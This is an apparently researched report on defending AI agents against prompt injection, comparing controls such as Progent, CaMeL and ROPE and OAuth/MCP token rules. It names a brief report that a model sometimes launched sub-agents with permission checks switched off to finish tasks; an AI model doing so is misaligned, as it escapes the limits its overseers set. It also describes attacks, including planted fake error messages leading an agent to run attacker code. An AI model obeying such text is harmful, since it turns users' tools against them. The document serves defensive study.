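A long run of failed attacks doesn't show that a better attack would also fail. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.05%. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

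These experiments measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often criminals attempt them. The number of successful attacks depends on both. At a success rate of 0.1%, ten thousand malicious emails would produce about ten successes. If attackers' own agents made it cheap to send more emails, the extra volume could offset a fall in the success rate.

### Several agents working together

In the invoice task, a sub-agent read the twelve attachments and returned a summary to the orchestrator, which never opened them. This might make it easier for an attacker to mislead the orchestrator, because the summary comes from inside the system.

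In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked systems in which an orchestrator assigned work to agents that could browse the web, read files or run code. They planted text that looked like an error message, along with instructions for fixing the error. The agent that read the text reported the error to the orchestrator, which planned the fix and told the code-running agent to carry it out. That agent then ran the attacker's code.

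The attack could work even when the agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful requests when tested separately. The reading agent only had to report what it found, and the code-running agent received an ordinary instruction from its own orchestrator, with little to show that a stranger had written it. A refusal may not stop such an attack either, because an orchestrator can reword the request or give it to a different agent to finish its task.

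Models have become much better at resisting planted text since then, so success rates from early 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. But the weakness in how agents pass on information could remain, because exploiting it doesn't require any one agent to obey an obvious attack. Surapani and colleagues add that sub-agents may have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials, which create more points where an agent's authority can differ from what the user delegated.

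The large tests described above provide little evidence on this point. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues report, a single agent read the attacker's text directly and had one turn to respond. A sub-agent's summary might drop a planted instruction, making the system safer than those rates suggest, or restate it as a plain finding, making the system less safe. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail as an open problem. They also warn that testing each agent separately can miss failures that arise only when agents interact.

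Sub-agents can end up with too much freedom even without an attacker. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. It found very rare cases in which the model started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off in order to finish the user's task. If planted text reached one of those sub-agents, a check that would have stopped the main agent would not apply.

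## Experiments on controls in the orchestration layer

Planted text still sometimes fools even the best models, so researchers have built controls that limit what a fooled agent can do. These controls run in the ordinary software around the model and don't rely on the model to notice an attack.

One experiment suggests that checks outside the model might work better than defences that rely on it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of stopping a model from revealing secrets against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in application code, which examined each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But it's much easier to spot a known secret in an answer than to decide whether a tool call serves the user's purpose.

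### Checking every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy enforcement point that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its inputs. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the software refuses any call that no rule allows. The check doesn't use a model, so a persuasive email can't influence it.

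Suppose the clerk's employer has connected tools for reading mail, looking up payments, editing supplier records and sending payments. A policy for her request to summarise unpaid invoices could look like this:

```
Operator's rules, for every task:
    forbid send_payment
    forbid edit_supplier

Rules for this task:
    allow read_mail        if mailbox = "clerk" and folder = "inbox"
    allow look_up_payment  if invoice_number contains only digits

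Otherwise:
    refuse the call and tell the agent why
```

The agent first calls `read_mail` with the clerk's mailbox and inbox as inputs. The call matches an "allow" rule, so the mail server returns the forty messages. If the thirty-first message contains a demand for urgent payment and the agent calls `send_payment` for £2,000, the operator's first rule forbids the call. The software returns a refusal, and the agent can continue with the summary.

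The default would have refused the payment even without the operator's rule, but that rule matters because a task's own rules can change while the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in a colleague's email. The agent doesn't learn that it has to post a message on Slack until it opens the email.

Progent has a language model write the task's rules and propose changes to them. The model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, the model judges whether that kind of call could justify a change, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new set of rules.

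The result may contain an attack, so Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare the proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that P forbids, written A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. Even an approved change can't override the operator's fixed rules.

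Shi and colleagues tested this mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. To imitate a careless user, they approved every request for wider permissions. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. With the first version of the policy and no updates, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from working out in advance what the task needed.

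The paper gives no figures for extra time or tokens, but its design adds one model call at the start and one or two after each tool call. A task with seven tool calls would therefore need between 8 and 15 extra model calls.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports low attack success rates against Progent, in a small replication on an open-weight model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards.

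AgentSpec, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses explicit rules that run when a particular event occurs, such as an attempted payment. These rules can only test what the software can observe. For example, a rule against paying unverified suppliers works only if some system records which suppliers staff have verified.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Rules about tools and inputs help less when the task requires a dangerous action. If the clerk asks the agent to update supplier records from the month's mail, the policy has to allow `edit_supplier`, so a safe decision depends on provenance.

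CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three main parts, which are two language models and an interpreter that runs programs. They would handle the original invoice task as follows:

1. The "privileged" model reads only the clerk's sentence and writes a short program. The program fetches the messages, extracts an invoice number and amount from each, looks up the payments and lists the unpaid invoices.
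2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from a message, a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the message and returns the detail.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before every tool call.

The model that wrote the program never reads the thirty-first message, so the message can't add a step. It can still put a false amount in the summary.

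If the clerk had asked for supplier records to be updated, the program would include a call to `edit_supplier`. The interpreter would have a record that the new bank details came from an outsider's email, and a policy could block the edit for that reason. Someone has to write that policy and decide which sources to trust.

The main drawback of this design is that the program has to anticipate everything the agent may encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that control a whole computer. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls on AgentDojo. They also had about 40 branches to cover what might appear on the screen.

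*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the model keep planning as it works. If the whole conversation were marked as untrusted once the agent read an outsider's email, and sensitive tools were blocked from then on, many legitimate tasks would stop halfway.

FIDES instead stores the email in a variable, so the planning model sees only the variable's name. It hides a result only when showing it would make the conversation less trustworthy or more confidential. The model can request an inspection of a hidden value, which must return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, though the answer may still be false. Shi and colleagues point out that an operator also has to label the data sources in advance.

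### Deriving permissions from a plan

MiniScope, also in Zhou and Zhang's survey, chooses a set of permissions that covers the agent's proposed plan. It makes the requests to outside services on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds a reusable credential.

The result depends on how finely each service divides its permissions. If the finance system offers one permission for both viewing and editing, MiniScope can't grant one without the other. The result also depends on the agent's plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that could produce a report by processing confidential records on its own machine or by sending them to a hosted service. Only the second plan discloses the records to another company. Even the smallest set of permissions that a careless plan needs may therefore be larger than the task requires.

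The best evidence for deriving permissions in advance comes from Progent, which had a 2.5% attack success rate with its first policy alone. AgentDojo's Tool Filter is a cruder version: a model picks the tools that a task needs, and the software removes the rest. It did well on AgentDojo but not on tasks that the agent couldn't plan from the start.

### How much usefulness the controls cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Tests in 2026 confirmed that it stops attacks but found that it does not complete a comparable share of tasks.

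*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran adaptive attacks against ten defences, including the kind that fixes an agent's actions in advance, which Nasr and colleagues had left out. A language model rewrote each planted message over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions. This raised the success rate against PIGuard, a text filter, from zero to 28% on GPT-4o Mini. Across five models, the adaptive attack succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent and 1.8% against CaMeL.

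Six rounds is far fewer than the 800 tries that Nasr and colleagues allowed, so a more persistent attacker might do better. But there is good reason to expect these controls to hold up, because a fixed rule refuses the resulting call even if an email is worded well enough to get past a filter that looks for suspicious text.

Both defences reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, even though the tasks were fairly simple. Progent reduced it by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and CaMeL by 25 to 51 points.

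The losses were much larger on open-ended tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing something new. A control can score well on the other 91 by making the agent stick to its first plan. They wrote 60 harder tasks that all require a change of plan and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checking out. These tasks take seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer the agent more tools.

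GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks with no defence, five with Tool Filter, four with Progent and none with CaMeL. Tool Filter often removed tools that the agent turned out to need. Progent's policy writer made mistakes when setting permissions for so many tools, and these accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL's program could not include steps that the agent learned about later.

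No attacks on CaMeL succeeded in this test, but this is weak evidence of security because an agent that can't finish any task has few chances to do harm. The models were also fairly old, and a better model might write better policies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 15 tasks under Progent and 31 without a defence.

Li and colleagues suggest that training models to resist attacks may be the more practical approach. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time. But those attacks used a fixed message, while Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time against a model from the same project. Li and colleagues' comparison therefore makes training look safer than it is.

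Attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn usually plant a message to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the task the agent is already doing. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a false claim that policy requires adding $175 for repairs. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that allows it to use the refund tool doesn't stop it from refunding too much.

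Progent barely reduced the attack success rate across 90 such cases, from 17.0% to 15.4%. In a closer look at two models, it blocked eight of the 116 corrupted calls the agents attempted. CaMeL cut the success rate to 1.3% by requiring details such as the amount or recipient to come from trusted fields, but it completed only 13% of tasks when there was no attack.

The table brings these tests together. "Tasks completed" is the rate without an attack.

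| Test | Measure | No control | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks with adaptive attacks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Attack success | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| | Tasks completed | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Attack success | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| | Tasks completed | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted tasks, average of five models | Attack success | 17.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
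| | Tasks completed | 95.3% | 74.9% | 13.3% |

The control with the best balance on the corrupted tasks relies on a model. It is the component of DRIFT that removes suspicious text from tool results before the agent reads them. With only this component, agents completed 98% of tasks and attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time. It was much better at removing false instructions than false facts, which can look much like true ones. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, it fully removed about 80% of the messages that told the agent what to do, but only about 30% of those that misstated the situation or the meaning of a record.

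Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the user leaves more of the action unspecified. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. On GPT-4o Mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded 43% of the time when the user had given every detail, 64% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 88% when the user had told it to follow whatever instructions were in a document. Progent largely removed this pattern, though on DeepSeek V4 Flash the adaptive attack still succeeded in five of 24 cases in the last group. The clerk can therefore reduce her risk by asking the agent to update one named supplier's record instead of telling it to deal with her mail.

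### Isolating execution

Rules about tool calls work best when each tool does one thing and has clearly labelled inputs. Coding agents often use a single tool that runs shell commands, and one command line can contain several operations. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to such an agent by splitting each command into parts and checking them against a list of permitted operations. It also tested a CaMeL-style control. Neither measurably improved security across five models. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it suggests that a control tested on office tools may not protect a coding agent.

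A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, regardless of the command's text, so it is better suited to shell commands. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that work at this level. AgentBound confines the programs that run MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser's requests. ZTAC identifies the exact object an operation will affect, decides whether to allow the operation, and confirms at the moment of use that it reaches the same object. Without that confirmation, an attacker might get approval for a harmless file and then swap in another. Systems like these can catch effects that a check inside the agent's own software would miss.

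A sandbox does little to prevent the misuse of actions it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email. A planted instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, because the sandbox cannot distinguish this from normal use of the email program.

Sandboxes can also fail. Worty and Madder escaped the sandbox around OpenAI's issue-labelling agent, and the agent that broke into WorkOS had first escaped from an isolated test environment. An operator should therefore keep powerful credentials in a separate service, away from the sandbox, so that an escape doesn't immediately give the attacker access to other systems.

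### Human approval

Progent's tests also provide some evidence on human approval. Shi and colleagues compared four ways of handling policy changes. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the policy stayed fixed, 1.0% when the software approved every change, and just under 1.0% when it refused every request for wider permissions. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every request for wider permissions.

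That last result depends on an ideal reviewer, who never gave the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool and always rejected requests to add a malicious address. It shows what careful review could achieve, but not how a busy clerk would respond. The 1.0% rate is more useful for predicting what happens when people click "allow" by reflex, because it applies when the user agrees to everything, so even a careless user would get most of the protection on AgentDojo.

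Progent also required approval fairly rarely, because only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's permissions and the solver let the others through automatically. People may pay more attention to rare requests than to frequent ones, although the experiment did not measure this. The share of updates that need approval would probably be higher on open-ended tasks, where an agent discovers more of what it needs as it works.

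Other researchers have tried to replace routine prompts with decisions a user makes once. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes Janus, which first applies the user's standing rules and sends any call they don't approve to a permission assistant that can consult the user. Another system lets people set reusable rules to allow, ask about or deny actions according to their consequences. The clerk might allow all payment lookups, deny all payments and have the system ask about any change to a supplier's record. Prudentia gives the agent the policies during planning so that the agent can choose a route that needs fewer approvals.

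Some systems go further and predict what the user would have chosen. This saves the user more effort, but the user has to trust those predictions in the cases their rules don't cover.

The person reviewing the remaining requests needs to know what they are approving. An agent that has read a malicious email might describe a change of bank details as a routine correction. SUDP, another system in the survey, ties each approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description, so the agent can't get approval for one action and perform another. The approval must also come from the right person, which did not happen in the ServiceNow demonstration.

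### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Checking each call separately can let an agent email out a salary file, or send £5,000 in five payments when its limit is £1,000 per payment.

To stop this, the software has to track what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang report that Bounded Agents records each session's actions and spending and rejects combinations its rules prohibit. Its guarantee assumes that the software checks actions one at a time. If two sub-agents simultaneously request the last £1,000 of a budget, separate checks might approve both. It also assumes that the rules are adequate, so someone has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance.

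Other systems check the order of events and how values move between calls. VIGIL, for example, could enforce a rule that no text from the salary file goes into an outgoing email. These systems can check only the calls they observe, so they would miss a copy of the file that another program made.

### Wrong policies and flawed orchestrators

A control can enforce its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent includes tools that check for invalid or overlapping rules, but they can't check whether a valid rule reflects what the company wants.

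Policies written by a model have other weaknesses. In most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB, the model allowed malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones. When people with more knowledge of the tools wrote the rules, the attack success rate fell to zero. The same paper on cryptography also warns that planted text could cause the model to loosen the rules. Progent's solver would detect the wider permissions, but the agent would still get them if a person approved the change.

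The orchestration software can also have flaws. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features, such as error handling, make it hard to guarantee where information flows. For example, whether a program stops with an error can reveal something about a value it was supposed to keep hidden. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

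*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) takes this approach and reports holes in CaMeL's defences. The paper's agent runs on a formally verified interpreter, meaning a mathematical proof shows that the interpreter follows its specification. The agent could carry out realistic banking tasks from AgentDojo, although some kinds of task required weaker defences. The language makes each exception explicit, so a reviewer can see where the protection is weaker.

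A proof about the interpreter does not cover the rest of the orchestration layer. Even a perfect interpreter would not have stopped the intruder at Composio, who got in through a monitoring tool, or the one at LiteLLM, who used a leaked master key.

### The defenders' replies

Shi and colleagues leave to other defences any attack that needs no forbidden tool call, such as text that leads an agent to recommend one legitimate hotel over another. They removed two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests. Progent also does not cover attacks that change only the agent's answer, so it would not stop the clerk's agent from putting a false account number in its summary.

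An operator can combine a policy control such as Progent with a model that already resists attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 alone resisted most of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which succeeded 6.8% of the time. Adding Progent reduced the rate to 0.5%. An attack then has to fool the model and also use only calls that the policy allows. The corrupted refund needs only allowed calls, so combining the two controls would help less against it.

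For such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose accepting each important input only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund amount would have to come from the order record, regardless of what the buyer wrote. CaMeL can enforce rules like this, but its fixed program prevents it from completing many tasks.

Results for ROPE, which Ma and colleagues tested, suggest that a control can check the origin of inputs without such a large loss. ROPE allows a sensitive input only if the software can trace the value back to the user. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, GPT-4o Mini completed 28 of 60 without ROPE, 26 with it and only four with Progent. ROPE also reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%. The loss was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 22 tasks without ROPE and 15 with it.

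Some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so an independent replication would be valuable. Zhang and colleagues did not include ROPE in their tests of corrupted tasks, where the correct value often comes from a company record that the user has named but not read.

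## Authorisation protocols for agents, step by step

Checks in the orchestration layer can't help once an attacker has taken a token out of it. The intruder at LiteLLM found a token in the agents' platform and then used it directly with GitHub. GitHub had little besides the token on which to base its decision to accept or reject each request.

Authorisation protocols define what a token contains and how the receiving service should check it. Their specifications and formal proofs provide a different kind of evidence from experiments. A specification shows what is possible if everyone involved implements it, and a formal proof shows that a design has certain properties if its assumptions hold. Neither shows how many companies use the design or whether those companies have fewer breaches.

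### A token for the invoice task

To refuse a wrongful request, the mail server must be able to identify the user the agent is acting for, the agent making the call, the task, the service the token is for and when the permission ends. An API key may provide none of this information. As NIST points out, a key doesn't prove identity, so any person or program that has it can use it.

If the clerk makes her request at 10:00, her employer's login service could give the office agent a token like this:

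```
{
  "iss": "employer-login-service",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent" },
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "exp": "10:15",
  "authorization_details": [{
      "type": "mail-task",
      "task": "unpaid-invoices-0412",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "folder": "inbox"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the office agent's key" }
}
```

The login service (`iss`) signs the token, so the mail server can detect any alteration. The `sub` field names the user, `act` names the agent acting for her, `aud` names the service that should accept the token (the audience), and `exp` gives the expiry time, which is a number of seconds in real tokens. The `cnf` field ties the token to a cryptographic key.

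The task details use Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST describes as a response to coarse, static scopes. These details help only if the mail server's developers have written code to enforce them. A server that recognises only a general permission to read mail can't restrict the agent to one folder.

When the orchestrator starts a sub-agent at 10:02 to read the twelve attachments, the sub-agent should get a narrower token:

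```
{
  "iss": "employer-login-service",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "act": {
      "sub": "attachment-reader",
      "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "exp": "10:07",
  "authorization_details": [{
      "type": "mail-task",
      "task": "unpaid-invoices-0412",
      "actions": ["read-attachment"],
      "messages": ["the twelve message numbers"]
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the attachment reader's key" }
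}
```

The user, task and audience stay the same. The sub-agent can read twelve attachments for five minutes, and the mail server's log will show that the attachment reader, not the clerk, opened them.

### Getting the narrower token

The orchestrator can get the second token through OAuth token exchange, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues:

1. The orchestrator sends the login service its own token, a credential that identifies the sub-agent, and the permissions that the new token should have.
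2. The login service checks both credentials and decides whether this sub-agent may act for the clerk. The first token can include a field, `may_act`, that names who may.
3. The login service issues the new token, with the sub-agent as the current actor and the orchestrator nested inside.

Under the standard, the mail server bases its decision on the user and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. It can therefore log that the office agent was in the chain, but a company that wants to forbid certain chains has to do so at the login service, during the exchange. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* similarly argues that OAuth handles one actor working for another but does not fully settle what should happen when agent A delegates to agent B and B calls agent C.

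Ibrahim and Li object that long chains need many nested tokens, and that agents may come up with actions nobody listed in a scope. A token also names only one user. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals in one task, as it would if the clerk requested a payment and the treasurer had to approve it.

Another design lets the orchestrator narrow a token without contacting the login service. CAPMAS, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, uses tokens called macaroons. These rely on a function H that mixes a secret with a piece of text, and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The mail server keeps a secret K, and each restriction produces a new signature from the last:

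```
s0 = H(K,  "clerk's inbox, read only")
s1 = H(s0, "attachments of these twelve messages")
s2 = H(s1, "expires 10:07")
```

The orchestrator holds s0 and gives the sub-agent the three pieces of text and s2. The mail server can recompute s2 from K and check that it matches. The sub-agent could add a fourth restriction for a helper of its own, but it can't remove one, because that would require s1 or s0.

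This enforces attenuation mathematically, but only after someone has chosen the restrictions. CAPMAS chooses scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a choice may depend on a model, which can make mistakes. The mathematics prevents later agents from widening a permission, but it doesn't correct one that was too broad to begin with.

### Making a stolen token less useful

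Each token should name one audience, the service it is meant for. A finance system should refuse a token whose audience is the mail server. Without that check, a dishonest tool server could take the token an agent sends it and use it at another service. A thief can still use a stolen token at the service it names.

NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key held by the agent. The agent generates the key, and the token contains its fingerprint. With each request, the agent signs a short statement that includes the request's address, the time and a number it has not used before. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key.

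The protection depends on where the private key is stored. The attacker in the Drift breach took tokens from Drift's cloud environment and would probably have taken any private keys stored beside them. Hardware that signs statements without releasing the key is safer, because an attacker could misuse it only while still inside the system.

**Short token lifetimes** limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, which is five minutes for a ten-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day one. Short lifetimes help little if the thief also takes the refresh token, as happened at Drift. Some services therefore replace the refresh token each time an application uses it. If the thief and the real application both use the same refresh token, the service can detect the reuse and cancel the access.

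If a broker holds the token and makes each call itself, a malicious email can't make the agent leak the token, but it can still steer the agent into requesting a harmful call.

These mechanisms work best in combination. Audience and key restrictions would limit the damage from a leaked token, and a broker could store the private keys that DPoP needs. None of them prevents a token from giving its rightful holder too much authority.

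### The current MCP rules

MCP did not require authentication for remote servers when Anthropic released it in November 2024. According to Zhou and colleagues, the March 2025 version adopted OAuth 2.1, the June version added audience checks, and the November version changed how applications register. They suggest that these rapid changes may help explain why servers follow the rules unevenly.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in force since 28 July 2026, still makes authorisation optional. A remote server that supports authorisation "should" follow these rules, while a server on the user's own machine should get its credentials from its local environment. The 40% of servers that Zhou and colleagues found to be open therefore don't violate MCP merely by being open.

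For servers that use the full process, a connection works like this:

1. The agent's application sends a request without a token. The server refuses and points to the authorisation server that issues its tokens.
2. The application identifies itself to the authorisation server. The preferred method is now a document at a web address that the application's developer controls. Open registration, which was involved in the most common flaws that Zhou and colleagues found, remains only for compatibility with older systems.
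3. The application sends the user to a login page. Its request names the MCP server that the token is for.
4. After the user approves, the authorisation server returns a one-time code, and the application exchanges it for a token. PKCE must protect this exchange. If the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, the application must stop.
5. The application sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it.

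Agents may connect to many servers run by strangers, and one of these could trick the application into sending it an authorisation code from an honest authorisation server. The application must therefore record which authorisation server it expects and compare this with the name in the reply. Authorisation servers "should" include their names, but they don't have to. If a server omits its name and hasn't advertised that it includes one, the application goes ahead without this check. A later version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name mandatory.

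The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, describes further changes in July's version. An application must now specify to the authorisation server whether it is a web application or installed on a device, so the server can apply the right checks. The application also can't reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), it must register again if an MCP server switches to a new one.

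Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also bans token passthrough. Suppose the clerk's agent connects to an MCP server that calls the finance system. The MCP server must not forward the agent's token and must instead use a separate one issued by the finance system's authorisation server. Otherwise the finance system would accept a token meant for another service, and might not be able to tell the MCP server from the agent.

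The ban doesn't limit what the second token can access. An MCP server could comply with it and still call the finance system with the same powerful credential for every employee. The server would then have to check the clerk's permissions itself to avoid becoming a confused deputy.

MCP's rules on token theft are less strict. Authorisation servers are advised, but not required, to issue short-lived access tokens. They must replace refresh tokens after each use, but only for public clients, which are applications that can't store a secret securely because they run on users' machines. A broker normally runs on its own servers, so this requirement often won't cover the services that store the most tokens. MCP's list of underlying standards includes bearer tokens but not DPoP.

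MCP also has a weakness in how permissions grow. When a token lacks a permission that a call needs, the server names the missing scope, and the application can ask for a new token. It should request everything it previously requested as well as the new scope:

new request = earlier requests ∪ scopes needed now

This keeps the agent from losing a permission it still needs, but a long session tends to accumulate permissions. If the agent edits one supplier record at 10:00, its token may still allow edits at 16:00, when it is only summarising mail. Progent's rule does the opposite. Under MCP, an operator can limit the accumulation by starting a new session with a new token for each task.

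The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the application requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a developer can include any scope.

### Access between applications, and identities for agents

The Vercel employee could give an outside tool broad access to a work account by approving a consent screen. A proposed standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would move this decision to the employer. The identity company Okta promotes the approach as Cross App Access. For the clerk's agent, it would work as follows:

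1. The clerk logs in to the agent application through her employer's login service.
2. The agent application asks the login service for a signed statement that it may connect to the finance system for her.
3. The login service applies the company's policy and either issues the statement or refuses.
4. The finance system's authorisation server checks the statement and issues its own access token.

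The company can see and block connections in one place, and the clerk faces fewer consent screens. The proposal works only if both applications support it and accept the company's login service. An administrator can still approve a connection that is too broad.

In August 2026, NIST still described this as an emerging standard and put WIMSE in the same category. WIMSE is work by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, on identifying programs that run across several systems. It builds on existing methods such as SPIFFE, which gives a running program its own cryptographic identity so developers don't have to store a password in its configuration. A service can use such an identity to tell that the office agent is calling, but if one copy of the agent serves fifty clerks, the service must also be able to identify which clerk the agent is acting for.

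Transaction Tokens, another IETF draft, are meant to carry information about the original request through a chain of services and agents, so that each step can keep or narrow the authority. MCP's own rules cite a draft of OAuth 2.1, and its preferred method of registering applications comes from the first version of another draft.

Agents are harder to identify outside companies. A shop that receives an order may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is exploring how to give agents their own credentials tied to a user, but this work is at an early stage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) placed agent identities and delegated authority among the complex long-term questions. A year later, developers had more drafts but no single finished standard that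 covered the user, the agent, the task and the whole chain of delegation.

According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, MCP and Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise logins and broad scopes, while researchers have proposed more specific designs. SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request, so a supplier's agent could ask about an invoice without gaining the right to change it. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls.

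### Ending a task halfway

Suppose the clerk realises at 10:04 that she gave the agent the wrong instructions, and presses "stop". The orchestrator can stop planning at once, but the attachment reader is a separate process with its own token.

Revoking the orchestrator's token may not revoke the sub-agent's. The token exchange standard treats an exchange as a one-time event and leaves implementers to decide whether revoking the first token also revokes the second. The attachment reader could therefore keep its access until 10:07, or until the next morning if its token lasted a day.

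A revoked token may still work for a while. A service can check a signed token's signature and expiry time without contacting the login service, which is fast but doesn't detect revocation. If the service instead queries the login service on every call, revocation takes effect almost immediately, but each call is slower and depends on the login service being available. Short-lived tokens let a company use the faster check and limit the risk to a few minutes. An agent that makes a call every two seconds could still make 300 calls in ten minutes, so a service that sends payments has more reason to query every time than one that reads a calendar.

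Ibrahim and Li's system also checks every request. It adds its delegation rules to a company's existing permissions without rewriting them, and an agent has to satisfy both sets. They prove that this preserves the original policy and that agents get access only through valid delegation. The proofs cover their model and rely on the software that evaluates the relations. Their benchmarks measure the extra running time on large artificial sets of permissions, so they don't show how the system performs inside a company.

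**Shared sub-agents.** Revocation is more complicated when several people's agents use the same sub-agent. Suppose the treasurer also has an agent, which sends reports to the attachment reader:

```
clerk      →  office agent  →  attachment reader
treasurer  →  audit agent   →  attachment reader
```

Shutting down the attachment reader would stop the clerk's task but also interrupt the treasurer's. Stopping only the office agent could leave the clerk's part of the work running.

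VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, instead revokes a single link in the delegation graph. A shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent path still authorises it. If the clerk cuts her link to the office agent, that agent loses its authority because it no longer has a path from any user. The attachment reader still has a path from the treasurer, so it can continue the treasurer's work.

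The attachment reader can keep running because the two paths are independent. If the audit agent had received its authority from the office agent instead of the treasurer, both paths would depend on the link that the clerk cut, and the attachment reader would have to stop too.

When the clerk's permissions end, the attachment reader must lose access to her mailbox but should keep access to the treasurer's reports. This is easiest if the reader has a separate token for each job. With a single token for both, the operator would have to either leave the clerk's mailbox open to the reader or interrupt the treasurer's work.

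**Queued actions.** An agent may request a payment that another program sends later. If that program checks only that someone approved the payment, it may send it after the approval has lapsed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving each state of an agent's authority a version number, called an epoch, which rises by one whenever the authority grows or shrinks.

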